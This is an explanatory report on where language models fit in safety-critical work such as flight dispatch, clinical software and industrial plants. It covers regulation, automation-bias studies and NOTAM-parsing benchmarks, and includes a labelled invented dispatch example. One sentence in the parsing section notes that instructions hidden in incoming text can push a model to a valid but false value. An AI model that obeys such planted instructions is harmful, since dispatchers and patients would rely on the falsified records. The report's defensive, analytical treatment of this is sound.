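# Where language models fit in safety-critical workflows: parsing, retrieval with citations, summarisation and ranked suggestions

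## What is a safety-critical workflow, and what can a language model do in it?

A safety-critical workflow is a series of steps in which an uncaught error can cause death, injury or serious damage, such as preparing a dose of chemotherapy or releasing an airliner for departure. People do some of the steps and software does others. Hospitals, airlines and industrial firms now also use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, for steps that are mostly reading and writing.

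The word "uncaught" matters because people and programs make mistakes in such work all the time, and many do no harm. A colleague or another program catches them before the commit, the step at which a proposed change takes effect in the live system or the world. For example, a nurse commits a dose by starting the infusion. Much of the argument over language models in this kind of work is about what checks the model's output before the commit.

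### Software that controls and software that informs

Engineers more often speak of safety-critical systems than of safety-critical workflows. Knight's 2002 survey, *Safety Critical Systems*, uses the term for systems whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. Some of his examples control equipment directly. The primary flight controls of the Boeing 777 run on three separate channels, each with three lanes that use different processors and compilers. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor shuts the reactor down when a problem arises, and its specification allowed at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Such software acts without anyone reading its output first. Computers that monitor or control physical equipment, as in power grids and water works, are collectively called operational technology (OT).

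Software can also cause deaths without controlling any equipment. On 26 October 1992, the London ambulance service switched the whole city from manual to computer-aided dispatch at once. The new system worked at first but became nearly useless as demand rose during the day, and Knight sees good reason to think that people died or were injured because ambulances came late. In his other example, which is even further removed from equipment, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned reactor operators in 1996 about 150 reported errors in two structural analysis programs, without knowing how nuclear plants had used them in their safety analyses. Knight concludes that many systems that only carry information are safety-critical. He concludes this while discussing network attacks, but the ambulance case supports it even though no attack was involved.

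The language models this report covers are used in informing software, which people use to read, search, record and plan. A person normally stands between that software and the physical world and has time to notice errors, but may miss them. For example, a wrong allergy entry in a patient's record can lead to harm even when the nurse follows every procedure correctly.

### How a language model produces text

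A language model takes a written prompt and estimates which token, a word or part of a word, is likely to come next. Big models of this kind are usually called large language models, or LLMs. A program adds each new token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its maximum length. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes this process in *Safe, responsible and effective use of LLMs*.

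The model's estimates are probabilities, and the program usually picks among the likely tokens with some randomness. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers each time, and one different token early on can change everything after it. Operators can reduce the randomness, which makes answers more consistent but not more accurate. Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, see benefits in information analysis and decision support, but call for careful human oversight because of this variability. They base their argument on a structured hazard analysis and call for field evidence on whether the proposed safeguards work. By contrast, a deterministic check in ordinary program code, such as a test that an end date falls after a start date, always gives the same result for the same model output.

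An answer can also be fluent and false, so polished wording is weak evidence that the content is right. DNV traces such answers to training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts a vast collection of text. Grammar and style recur in nearly every sentence of that collection, so the model learns them reliably, but a particular fact may occur once or never. A runway closure announced this morning won't be there, so the model can use it only if someone puts it in the prompt.

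Fabrication and omission are two kinds of error in a language model's output. Fabrication, which most people call hallucination, is content that the source does not support. An unsupported sentence is a fabrication even if it happens to be true, but a faithful copy of a mistake in the source is not. An omission is something in the source that the reader needed and the output left out. What counts as an omission depends on the reader, since a broken taxiway light may matter to a pilot but not to the person booking the crew's hotel rooms. A reader can check a sentence for fabrication by looking for its support in the source. To find an omission, the reader has to go through the source itself, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

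### The four tasks

| Task | Input | Output | Who uses the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Free text, such as a notice or a referral letter | Named fields with permitted values | Usually another program, then the person who works with that program |
| Retrieval with citations | A question and a collection of documents | An answer with references to passages | The person who asked |
| Summarisation | One long text or many short ones | A shorter text | A person who lacks the time to read everything |
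| Ranked suggestions | A situation, and options or rules for finding them | An ordered list, often with reasons | The person with authority to choose |

Parsing needs a schema, a fixed list of the fields, types and permitted values that the output must match. It has many uses in health care, and *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) lists medical coding, matching patients to clinical trials and maintaining disease registries. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on the computing sites that run AI, gives an industrial example. An operator might ask in plain words for response times to stay below 50 milliseconds during a maintenance window. The model turns the request into structured objectives and limits, and deterministic validation is meant to contain its errors. In the paper, the model's role is separate from executing the action.

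In retrieval with citations, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches the collection for passages relevant to the question. The model receives those passages and the question in its prompt and writes an answer that cites the passages. The answer can be bad because the search missed the right passage or because the model misstated a passage that the search found.

When summarising, a model has no schema or question to guide it. The instruction may be only "summarise this for the incoming shift", which leaves the model to select what matters. Ryan (2026) reports in *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs* that pilots can already see plain-language versions of the coded notices that warn them of closures and hazards. The original notices remain available beside them.

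Airlines already use ranked suggestions, though not always from a language model. Alaska Airlines, which has roughly 1,500 flights on a typical day, has used a program called Flyways to propose routes since 2021. In WLRN's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), an Alaska manager stresses that staff, not the program, choose the route after looking at the options. The software forecasts from traffic, wind and weather data, and WLRN does not describe it as a language model. AVweb's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Expands AI Into Airline Operations* describes a newer set of AI agents that evaluate responses to aircraft and crew disruptions and give their reasoning. Here, too, human operators remain responsible for acting on the recommendations.

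All four tasks leave room for human review, in which a qualified person checks an output and can change or reject it before it takes effect. The quality of this review depends on the reviewer's attention, which automation bias undermines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag.

### Four stages of automation

Human factors researchers classified such tasks long before language models. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the functions a machine can take over into four classes. *Information acquisition* is gathering and registering data, *information analysis* is working out what the data mean, *decision and action selection* is choosing among possible responses, and *action implementation* is carrying out the response. Each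 class can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate all four to different degrees. The main criterion for evaluating a design is its effect on human performance, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Secondary criteria include reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision or action.

Parsing belongs to information acquisition, since it turns text into data that other software can read. If the text is ambiguous, parsing also involves some analysis, because someone or something has to interpret the text before filling in the field. Retrieval with citations is mainly information analysis, although its search step is a form of acquisition. Summarisation is also information analysis, but leaving an item out of a summary comes close to deciding that it does not matter, because the reader cannot weigh an item they never see.

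Ranked suggestions fall under decision and action selection, at a fairly low level of automation because a person still makes the choice. But the model does part of the selecting when it produces the list, because the person is unlikely to choose an option that is missing from a list of three.

None of the four tasks reaches action implementation as long as a person commits the result. Parsing needs the most care, because if the parsed fields go directly into a live database, the model's output changes a record that everyone else relies on without a person approving the change.

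Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, criticises the model in a paper hosted by STS Roundtable. He argues that its stages still imply, as the older scales of automation did, that full autonomy is the goal. In his view, those scales cover only situations in which more automation means less human control. A tool that sorts a thousand notices and opens the original of any of them at a click arguably gives its user more automation and more control. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) responds to doubts about whether the model helps designers, and maintains that simplified and extended versions of it can. For the four tasks, the stages are useful for showing where an output goes next. They are a poor measure of danger, because a wrong closing time that enters during acquisition can spoil every later step, however carefully a person makes the final choice.

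### An invented example: a dispatcher plans a flight

The flight, airports and notices in this example are invented. The rules and the notice format are real.

An airline dispatcher plans and follows flights from the ground. Under the US regulations in eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, a domestic airline flight normally needs a dispatcher's specific authorisation to start. The dispatcher must also give the pilot all available current information on airport conditions and on faults in navigation facilities that may affect the flight's safety. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility for operational control* (2014) makes the pilot and dispatcher jointly responsible for planning before departure. Both sign the dispatch release, which eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release* allows only if both believe the flight is safe.

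Much of the information about airports arrives as NOTAMs, short coded notices about closures, hazards and broken equipment. Turner (2018), in *ICAO sees Artificial Intelligence as the NORM*, reported more than one million NOTAMs a year, with over 30,000 sometimes active at once.

On the morning of 14 October 2026, a dispatcher is planning a domestic flight from Ashfield to Brennan, due to land at 15:30 UTC. The forecast ceiling (the height of the cloud base) at Brennan is 1,500 feet. For domestic flights, the dispatcher must name at least one diversion airport, called an alternate, in the release unless forecasts show a ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles from an hour before arrival to an hour after. This flight therefore needs an alternate, and Calloway, Dunning and Eastlake are within reach.

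**Parsing.** One of the morning's notices concerns Calloway:

`A) KQCA B) 2610141200 C) 2610142000 E) RWY 09/27 CLSD`

Pilot Institute's *What Are NOTAMs?* explains that A is the location, B the start, C the end and E the condition. The model turns the line into fields: airport KQCA, runway 09/27, status closed, from 12:00 to 20:00 UTC on 14 October. A deterministic check confirms that the end comes after the start and that Calloway has a runway 09/27. At Brennan a notice reads "ILS RWY 18 U/S". The code U/S, which is in the list of phrases in *Section 3. Use of Terms* from the FAA (the US aviation regulator), means out of service. The ILS is the radio system that guides aircraft down to the runway in poor visibility. Dunning's notice reads "AD AP CLSD EXC 1HR PPR", a wording that appears in the FAA's *Appendix A. Examples*. It closes the airport except to aircraft that arrange permission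 an hour ahead, and a schema that permits only "open" or "closed" cannot record that exception.

**Retrieval with citations.** Calloway has a second, shorter runway, which is still open. The dispatcher asks a search tool whether the airline lets this type of aircraft land there when the runway is wet. The tool finds passages in the company manual, and the model answers in two sentences with a reference to the section, which the dispatcher can open and read.

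**Summarisation.** The night shift has left a log of sixty entries about phone calls with airports, maintenance and late crews. The model reduces the log to half a page, which the dispatcher reads at the start of the shift. According to one log entry, Eastlake has only one working fuel truck until the evening, so a flight diverted there could wait hours to leave again.

**Ranked suggestions.** Ordinary code first removes any airport whose forecast weather is below the minimum that the airline must apply to alternates. All three pass. The model then ranks Dunning first, Calloway second and Eastlake third, with a line of reasons for each drawn from the parsed notices, the manual and the log. If the exception is missing from Dunning's record, or the fuel truck is missing from the summary, the list may show no sign of the omission.

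The dispatcher picks Calloway and enters it in the release, which the dispatcher and the pilot then sign. In this example their signatures are the commit. Reversibility is the ability to restore the earlier state after a wrong output and before harm is done. This is easy while the aircraft is at the gate, because the dispatcher and pilot can still amend the release, and harder once the aircraft has taken off and is burning fuel. Auditability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards what went into the system, what came out and who accepted it. For this flight, an investigator would want, among other things, the three airports in the order they appeared on the dispatcher's screen.

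## Why are these four tasks allowed when safety decisions are not?

The airline in the invented example lets a language model read notices and rank airports, but not sign the dispatch release. Hospitals and plant operators usually set similar limits. The argument for these limits has three premises: the model's output is a proposal that changes nothing until someone accepts it, checking the proposal takes less work than producing it would have, and a person or a deterministic check can stop the proposal before it takes effect. When all three hold, most wrong outputs waste some time but do no harm. When a model makes the safety decision itself, its output takes effect directly, and no later step can catch a mistake.

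### Machines already make safety decisions

The argument is compatible with machines making safety decisions, as the automatic shutdown system at Sizewell B does. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) mentions similar automation without machine learning, including the fixed logic in industrial controllers and some of the systems that bring a plant to a safe state. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the US and six other countries.

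The evidence for a large language model's reliability comes mostly from tests, because nobody can yet read one line by line and compare it with a specification, as engineers can with fixed logic. Suppose a regulator asked for Sizewell's figure of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. A model with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of one in 10,000, this probability drops below 5% only after about 30,000 tests, and a single failure raises the number needed to about 47,000. The tests also have to resemble real demands, and they lose much of their value when the supplier changes the model. An airline could collect 30,000 real notices within weeks, but nobody could collect that many real reactor emergencies.

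Checking the model's outputs makes the requirement much easier to meet. If the model gets one output in 50 wrong and the check misses one wrong output in 20, then one output in 1,000 is both wrong and uncaught. These figures are invented, and the second is harder to estimate in practice, because a reviewer who caught 19 errors in 20 during a trial may catch fewer after a month of correct outputs.

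### When an output stops being a proposal

A parsed field that goes straight into other software is no longer a proposal, because it takes effect without anyone signing off on it. For example, a planning program might read "runway 09/27 closed" and silently drop Calloway from the possible alternates.

US medical law separates recommendations from instructions. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some software for clinical decisions out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the current reading of that law by the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices. The agency issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version only three weeks old, and FDA lists it as final guidance, though it does not bind anyone. To stay outside the definition, software must meet four criteria:

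1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from instruments.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that professional recommendations.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

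*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, calls the resulting groups "non-device" and "device" software. Hospitals can use both, but device software falls under FDA's device regulation.

Under the third criterion, FDA accepts software that gives a list of options, prioritised or not. For example, a program may take a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation from a heart-monitor report and rank the treatments for the doctor. Software that issues a specific diagnosis or a treatment directive fails the criterion. FDA still counts software that gives a single recommendation as a device, but does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In one of FDA's examples, the software recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and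 earlier antibiotics.

That concession is sensible, since padding the list with bad options would help nobody. But it also makes a recommendation more like an instruction, because a doctor who sees only one antibiotic has nothing on the screen to compare it with.

FDA limits the concession further when a decision is urgent, because it considers a professional unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can qualify, but the same software predicting an event in the next 24 hours remains under full oversight. FDA draws the same distinction between choosing a care pathway for chronic low back pain and choosing one for back pain after an accident.

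Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), also a law firm's commentary, points out that the agency moved the limit on time-critical uses from the third criterion to the fourth without defining "time critical". A day is evidently too short for cardiovascular risk, but developers have to guess whether the limit covers a tool that advises on decisions due by the end of a shift.

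### When checking costs as much as doing the work

Let *d* be the time a person needs to do a task by hand, *c* the time to check the model's output, and *q* the share of outputs that the reviewer rejects and redoes. The average time with the model is *c* + *qd*, so the model saves time only if *c* is less than (1 − *q*)*d*. If a dispatcher needs 60 seconds to type a notice into fields and 10 seconds to compare the model's fields with the notice, and rejects one output in 20, the average time falls from 60 seconds to 13.

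Checking a language model's summary of the shift log thoroughly enough to rule out omissions takes longer than writing the summary without the model, so the model saves time only if the reviewer doesn't check for omissions. An airline that relies on saving that time has accepted some risk of omissions, even if it hasn't documented that decision.

Retrieval and ranking fall in between, because part of the check is quick. Opening the cited section of a manual takes seconds, but making sure that no amendment elsewhere overrides it requires a second search. Ordinary code can check that the forecast for each airport in a ranked list meets the minimum, but checking that Dunning should rank first requires comparing the airports, which repeats the task the dispatcher gave the model.

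Deterministic checks take almost no compute per output and stay consistent over many outputs, but they catch only the errors that someone thought to write a rule for. For example, a program can reject a closure of runway 09/27 at an airport that has no such runway, but it can't detect that the model confused two existing runways unless it has another source to compare.

Independent evidence also makes checking easier for people. CISA and its co-authors advise plants to train staff to check AI outputs against other sensor readings, such as temperature and voltage, and against their own senses. An engineer can confirm a claim that a pump is overheating by measuring its temperature, but no comparable instrument can confirm a claim that nothing else in last night's log matters.

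Much of FDA's advice on the fourth criterion is about giving clinicians what they need to check the software's recommendations. Developers should state the intended users and patients and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and validated the software. They should also show the relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values, and put the most important information first. They may summarise the general method, which can be AI, at a level of detail that suits the user.

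A language model could therefore meet the criterion if the clinician can check its recommendation against the guideline and the patient's record, even if the clinician can't follow the model's computation. But the criterion concerns whether the software is intended to make this check possible, and a clinician may still not open the guideline. FDA acknowledges this problem and warns that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent.

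### Can the person take over when the automation fails?

Having a person before the commit protects the workflow only if that person still understands the situation. Researchers were using simulations to study this kind of understanding long before language models existed. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree was higher if the automation did more within one of the four stages defined by Parasuraman and colleagues or reached a later stage.

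Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by results. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two orders agreed. Tau is +1 when the orders match exactly and −1 when one reverses the other.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
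| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better performance in ordinary operation and worse performance after a breakdown. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers then looked separately at the six experiments that compared automated information analysis with automated action selection. The average in these experiments rose to +0.68 for ordinary performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers attribute this to people keeping a better grasp of the situation when they choose actions themselves. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever having to take over manually is a serious concern.

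This is the best quantitative support for the usual boundary between these four tasks and safety decisions. Only ranking involves selecting an action, and a dispatcher who compares three airports still makes the choice, which is much more than confirming a preselected airport.

The figure of −0.90 needs caution, though, because it comes from a follow-up analysis of at most six experiments. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and 14 used students as participants. A breakdown also meant that the automation stopped completely and participants had to do its work by hand. A language model that omits the broken fuel truck keeps running, and the dispatcher gets no signal to take over. The takeover results cannot show whether such errors are easier to cope with, because the rest of the tool still works, or harder, because nobody notices them.

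More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. They would rather build design principles inductively. If they are right, a hospital or a power company may still find the general direction of the findings useful, but could not rely on the numbers to set a safe degree of automation.

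An older experiment casts some doubt on the view that analysis is the harmless stage to automate. In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, a 2002 study for NASA, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues had 40 students play a simplified form of air traffic control. The students searched a mostly hidden radar screen through a small movable window and cleared each aircraft to land with two mouse clicks. They also watched a gauge on a second screen. When a student's attention to the gauge fell well below the level reached in training, the experimenters switched on automation without telling the student, and switched it off when attention recovered.

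One group of eight worked by hand throughout, and each of the other four had help with a single stage:

- For information acquisition, the computer moved the window and could lock on to aircraft.
- For information analysis, it displayed a table with each aircraft's speed, distance and risk of collision.
- For decision-making, it sorted the aircraft by priority, which amounts to a ranked list.
- For action implementation, it issued the landing clearance after the first click.

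While the automation was on, students watched the gauge better with automated search or clearance than with the analysis table. Students with automated clearance also seemed to handle the most aircraft, but the difference was only marginally significant. Kaber and colleagues conclude that people adapt better to automation that switches on and off when it gathers information and carries out actions than when it analyses and decides. They suggest that the table held the students' attention and gave them more to think about.

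The evidence against the ranked list is weaker than that conclusion implies, because the clearest differences involved the analysis table. To even out the workload, the researchers also gave the groups with the table or the ranked list six aircraft at a time, and the groups with automated search or clearance five. The automation never gave wrong advice, so the experiment does not contradict the finding that people cope badly when automated action fails. For language models, the main lesson is that a summary or an extra panel of advice is one more thing to read and may take attention from something else.

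### Power plants and water works

The nine agencies write in a list of risks that models such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions on its own and can fabricate plausible falsehoods. Safety here means physical safety. The guidance advises owners of critical infrastructure and has no legal force.

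CISA and its co-authors also describe where AI typically runs in a plant, using the Purdue Model, a common way of dividing an industrial network into levels from the machinery up to the office.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators (devices that move equipment) | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that detect anomalies or help keep a known safe state |
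| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | Improving workflows, including with LLMs and AI agents, and analysing plant data |

Predictive models trained on measurements typically run at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice, and following it doesn't make a plant safe. The agencies count better maintenance schedules among the benefits of language models. If a model in the office leaves a relief valve off the inspection list and the planner accepts the list, the valve goes uninspected, even though the model never connects to the machinery.

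The reasons behind the verdict also apply when a person makes every decision. The agencies warn that a fabricated answer gives operators false information to decide with, and that the results can include unsafe operating conditions and damaged equipment. They add that operators who depend on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand.

The agencies still allow AI to make recommendations to operators, but advise owners to limit its active control of equipment when no person is in the loop. They treat bad information as a risk for owners to manage, and a safety decision by a language model as something to avoid almost entirely. This difference in degree is reasonable because an operator can check a doubtful recommendation against the instruments, provided the instruments are there and the operator has time to look.

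### Annex 22 and the making of medicines

Annex 22 is a planned addition on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules for making medicines. Under the draft published in July 2025, manufacturers should not use language models in critical applications, meaning those with a direct effect on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The European Medicines Agency's notice *Good manufacturing practice* explains that the restriction covers dynamic, adaptive and probabilistic models in general, and gives generative AI and LLMs as examples.

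There is a good case for that restriction. Drug makers validate a process by showing that it repeatedly gives the required result, which is harder if the model keeps changing or can produce different outputs from the same input. Patients also cannot check a tablet by looking at it, because one with too much of the active ingredient may look like any other.

The argument against the restriction is that it is too broad. Most records in a drug factory relate to data integrity in some way, so a strict reading could rule out a model that drafts a report for an expert to correct. Supporters of risk-based rules would judge each use by what it could damage and how likely someone is to notice. Responses to the 2025 consultation on the draft suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI and language models in medicines manufacturing.

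EMA is still considering those responses. On 30 June 2026 it held an open workshop session for experts, and the drafting group was to review their contributions in a closed session the next day. The agency wanted evidence about guardrails, which are controls that block or flag bad outputs. It asked how reliably they stop fabricated data, how they stay effective when the underlying model changes, and what human oversight manufacturers would still need. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

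Another question was whether the effort of checking the model's output could become so disproportionate that manufacturers should not use the model at all. The same problem arises on a small scale with the time formula for the shift log. If a drug maker needs a second system and a full expert review to trust a model's reading of a batch record, it may do better to have the expert read the record directly.

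EMA expects a report from the workshop. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a 16 June meeting between the agency and national medicines regulators, give early 2027 as the annex's publication date. Until then, manufacturers have a draft that excludes language models from critical work, and EMA is openly asking whether to relax that exclusion.

### Technology, task or consequence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how it divides work with people. Level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 covers teams of people and AI, and level 3 is advanced automation that acts largely by itself. Within level 1, EASA separates support for perceiving and analysing information (1A) from support for decisions (1B). Parsing, retrieval and summarisation would normally belong to 1A and ranked suggestions to 1B. The evidence required from a developer depends on both the level and how critical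 the application is, so a level 1 system can still face strict requirements.

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties, including human oversight under Article 14, for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, or because its use is on a list that includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. A listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because the system performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for an assessment that a person will make. The Act's preamble lists parsing (turning unstructured data into structured data) as an example of a narrow procedural task, and indexing and searching files as examples of preparatory work.

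The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law had delayed them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. At the June meeting, EMA and the national regulators asked for an analysis of how the omnibus could affect medicines.

| Rule | Legal force | What decides | Place of a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
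| OT guidance from CISA and eight other agencies | Advice | Mainly the task | Almost certainly not for safety decisions, typical in business networks |
| Draft Annex 22 | None yet | Technology and consequence together | Not in critical applications |
| FDA guidance | Non-binding reading of a statute | Type of input, task, and the chance to review | Outside device regulation if it meets all four criteria |
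| EASA's levels | Guidance | Division of work, then consequence | Usually level 1 for the four tasks |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties postponed | Intended use and consequence | High-risk in some uses, with exceptions for minor tasks |

These differences would affect, for example, a model that summarises the irregularities in a batch record for the person who decides whether the batch may go to patients. Under the draft Annex 22, the manufacturer probably could not use it, because the summary bears directly on product quality. By the reasoning of the OT guidance, the model could be acceptable, since it works on records and a person makes the decision. FDA's criteria do not apply to factories, but if its review test were used here, the answer would depend on whether that person has the time and the means to go back to the record.

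Rules based on technology are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to establish that a language model is present. But they also exclude harmless uses, and regulators have to revisit them as models change. Rules based on tasks match the reasons for the boundary more closely, but they depend on honest labels, and a supplier can call an instruction a recommendation. Rules based on consequences direct the most effort to where people could get hurt. However, the consequences of a summary are difficult to assess, because the harm may come from an omitted line and a decision someone makes several steps later.

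## How well do language models turn text into structured data?

Parsed fields often go straight into other software, so their error rate matters. In published tests, language models fill in most fields correctly. They do worse on long notices, on conditions such as "after passing RIVER", and on facts that the text implies but doesn't state.

### From a notice to a record

Suppose the airline in the invented example builds a parser for NOTAMs. A careful design has six steps:

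1. The system stores the original notice unchanged and links it to the record, so that anyone can compare the two later.
2. The model receives the notice and the schema in its prompt.
3. A program restricts the model's output to what the schema permits.
4. Deterministic checks test the values.
5. If the notice doesn't settle a field, the model enters "unclear" instead of a guess.
6. A record with an unclear field or a failed check goes into a queue, where a person completes it from the original notice.

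A schema can be quite detailed. The one in *Knots* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) for notices about runway lights has eight fields, including the airport, the runway, the kind of light and any distance in the notice. For approach lights, the permitted grades are full, intermediate, basic and none, and a system reduced to 300 metres counts as basic. Some of the rules in the prompt are safety decisions, such as the rule to record all of a runway's edge lighting as unavailable when only part of it is out.

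Many systems only ask for the right format in the prompt, but constrained decoding enforces it while the model writes. Before each new token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. For example, if a field allows only "open" and "closed", the model cannot write anything else in that field.

Constrained decoding guarantees only the format. Dunning is closed with an exception, but the model has to pick one of the two values, and either choice gives a valid record that misleads the dispatcher. A third value, "restricted", and a field for the exact wording would keep the exception. Constrained decoding also only partly protects against instructions hidden in an incoming text, which can still lead the model to choose a permitted but false value.

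Designers will not foresee every exception, but they can search old notices for fields to add. In *Knots*, an expert read 500 notices and marked useful information that had no field, such as snow or a restriction on certain aircraft types. A language model found 83% of these items with a single prompt, and 93% with a series of prompts in which it proposed, criticised and merged new fields. Liu and colleagues intend this for improving a schema in advance, not for live use.

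### Why a valid value can be false

*Structured Command Extraction from Air Traffic Control Communications Using Large Language Models* (Mekerishvili, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft, describes a case in which a model got a radio frequency wrong. A controller told a Ryanair flight to call Amsterdam on "one two three seven zero five", which means 123.705 MHz. The model parsed everything else correctly but entered 123.770. That is a plausible frequency in the right format, so only a comparison with the controller's words or with a list of the frequencies in use could reveal the error.

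Each kind of deterministic check catches some errors and passes others:

| Check | An error it catches | An error it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Type and range | A frequency of 1237.05 MHz | 123.770 instead of 123.705 |
| Relation between fields | A closure that ends before it starts | A start and an end that are both a day late |
| Lookup in a reference list | Flight KLM139, when no such flight is nearby | The callsign of another flight that is nearby |
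| Comparison with the source text | A number that the source doesn't contain | The right number in the wrong field |

In the thesis, the model wrote KLM139 when the controller had said "KLM one triple nine", meaning KLM1999. It also misspelled the waypoint OMELO all three times it came up, with spellings such as OMELLO and OMELON. Mekerishvili suggests checking callsigns and waypoints against lists, which would have caught both errors.

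Comparing a value with the source text doesn't work when the model had to infer the value. For example, a notice might give 300 metres of approach lights without using the word "basic", which is the grade for that length. It is usually safer to have the model copy the 300 and let ordinary code look up the grade in a table. The copied number can then be checked against the notice, and the code will apply the table the same way every time.

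### Two tests on NOTAMs

Researchers usually report parsing results as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the values the model extracts that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct values that the model finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a set of notices contains 100 values and the model fills in 90, of which 81 are right, precision is 0.90, recall is 0.81 and F1 is 0.85. F1 falls sharply when either precision or recall is low, so a model that fills in only the easy fields can't get a high score.

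For *Knots*, Liu and colleagues drew 12,347 NOTAMs from worldwide traffic in 2024, covering 1,484 airports. Two dispatchers independently filled in the fields for each notice, including meaning the text only implied. They agreed almost completely, and a senior colleague settled the differences. The researchers tested five models, most of them small or inexpensive. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on every kind of notice when the prompt included five worked examples.

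| Kind of notice | Rules per notice, on average | F1 without examples | F1 with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing aids | 4.7 | 0.958 | 0.963 |
| Ground facilities | 4.3 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| Flight hazards | 6.6 | 0.662 | 0.843 |
| Runways and taxiways | 6.4 | 0.805 | 0.842 |
| Airspace | 7.2 | 0.685 | 0.774 |

Handwritten text patterns, the traditional method, scored only about 0.36. The models had the most trouble with long notices that require many rules. Liu and colleagues give no scores for individual fields, but they list complicated time limits and facts that depend on aviation knowledge among the persistent errors. Asking the model to recheck doubtful fields fixed some of these errors but occasionally made a correct field wrong.

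Results are weaker under stricter scoring. *NOTAM-Evolve*, a paper by Liu, Fang and colleagues for the AAAI-26 conference, counts a notice as correct only if every field matches exactly. It calls the task "deep parsing" because the model has to combine the notice with reference data on airports and with aviation rules. On the paper's 10,000 notices, the best model, DeepSeek-R1, got an average of 82.8% right. It did best on taxiway notices (92.4%) and worst on lighting notices (72.5%).

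The researchers built their system from a small open model that got 45.8% right. They trained it in rounds on its own correct and incorrect outputs, gave it a lookup of airport data, had it parse five rewordings of each notice, and took the majority answer. The system reached 76.2%, or 72.1% without the rewordings and vote.

A record can lack needed information even when the system reads the text correctly. One notice closed Choiseul Bay airport to all operations without mentioning a runway. Typical systems recorded the airport and left the runway field empty, so a program searching for closed runways would miss the closure. The lookup supplied the missing runway.

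Models score lowest on lighting notices in *NOTAM-Evolve*, but in *Knots* they score highest on the landing-aid category, three quarters of which is lighting notices. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. If a model gets each of eight fields right 96% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all eight right 72% of the time. The close match with 72.5% is partly luck, since the models and datasets differ and F1 is not the same as accuracy. But a dispatcher needs the whole record to be right, so whole-record accuracy is more useful for planning.

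### Controller commands

Spoken instructions pass through a speech recogniser before the model parses them, which adds another source of error. Mekerishvili used about half an hour of recordings from a Dutch air traffic simulator, containing 514 instructions. The aim was to help pseudo-pilots, who play the pilots when controllers train. Llama 3.3, an open model, received five examples and background information such as the flights in the area.

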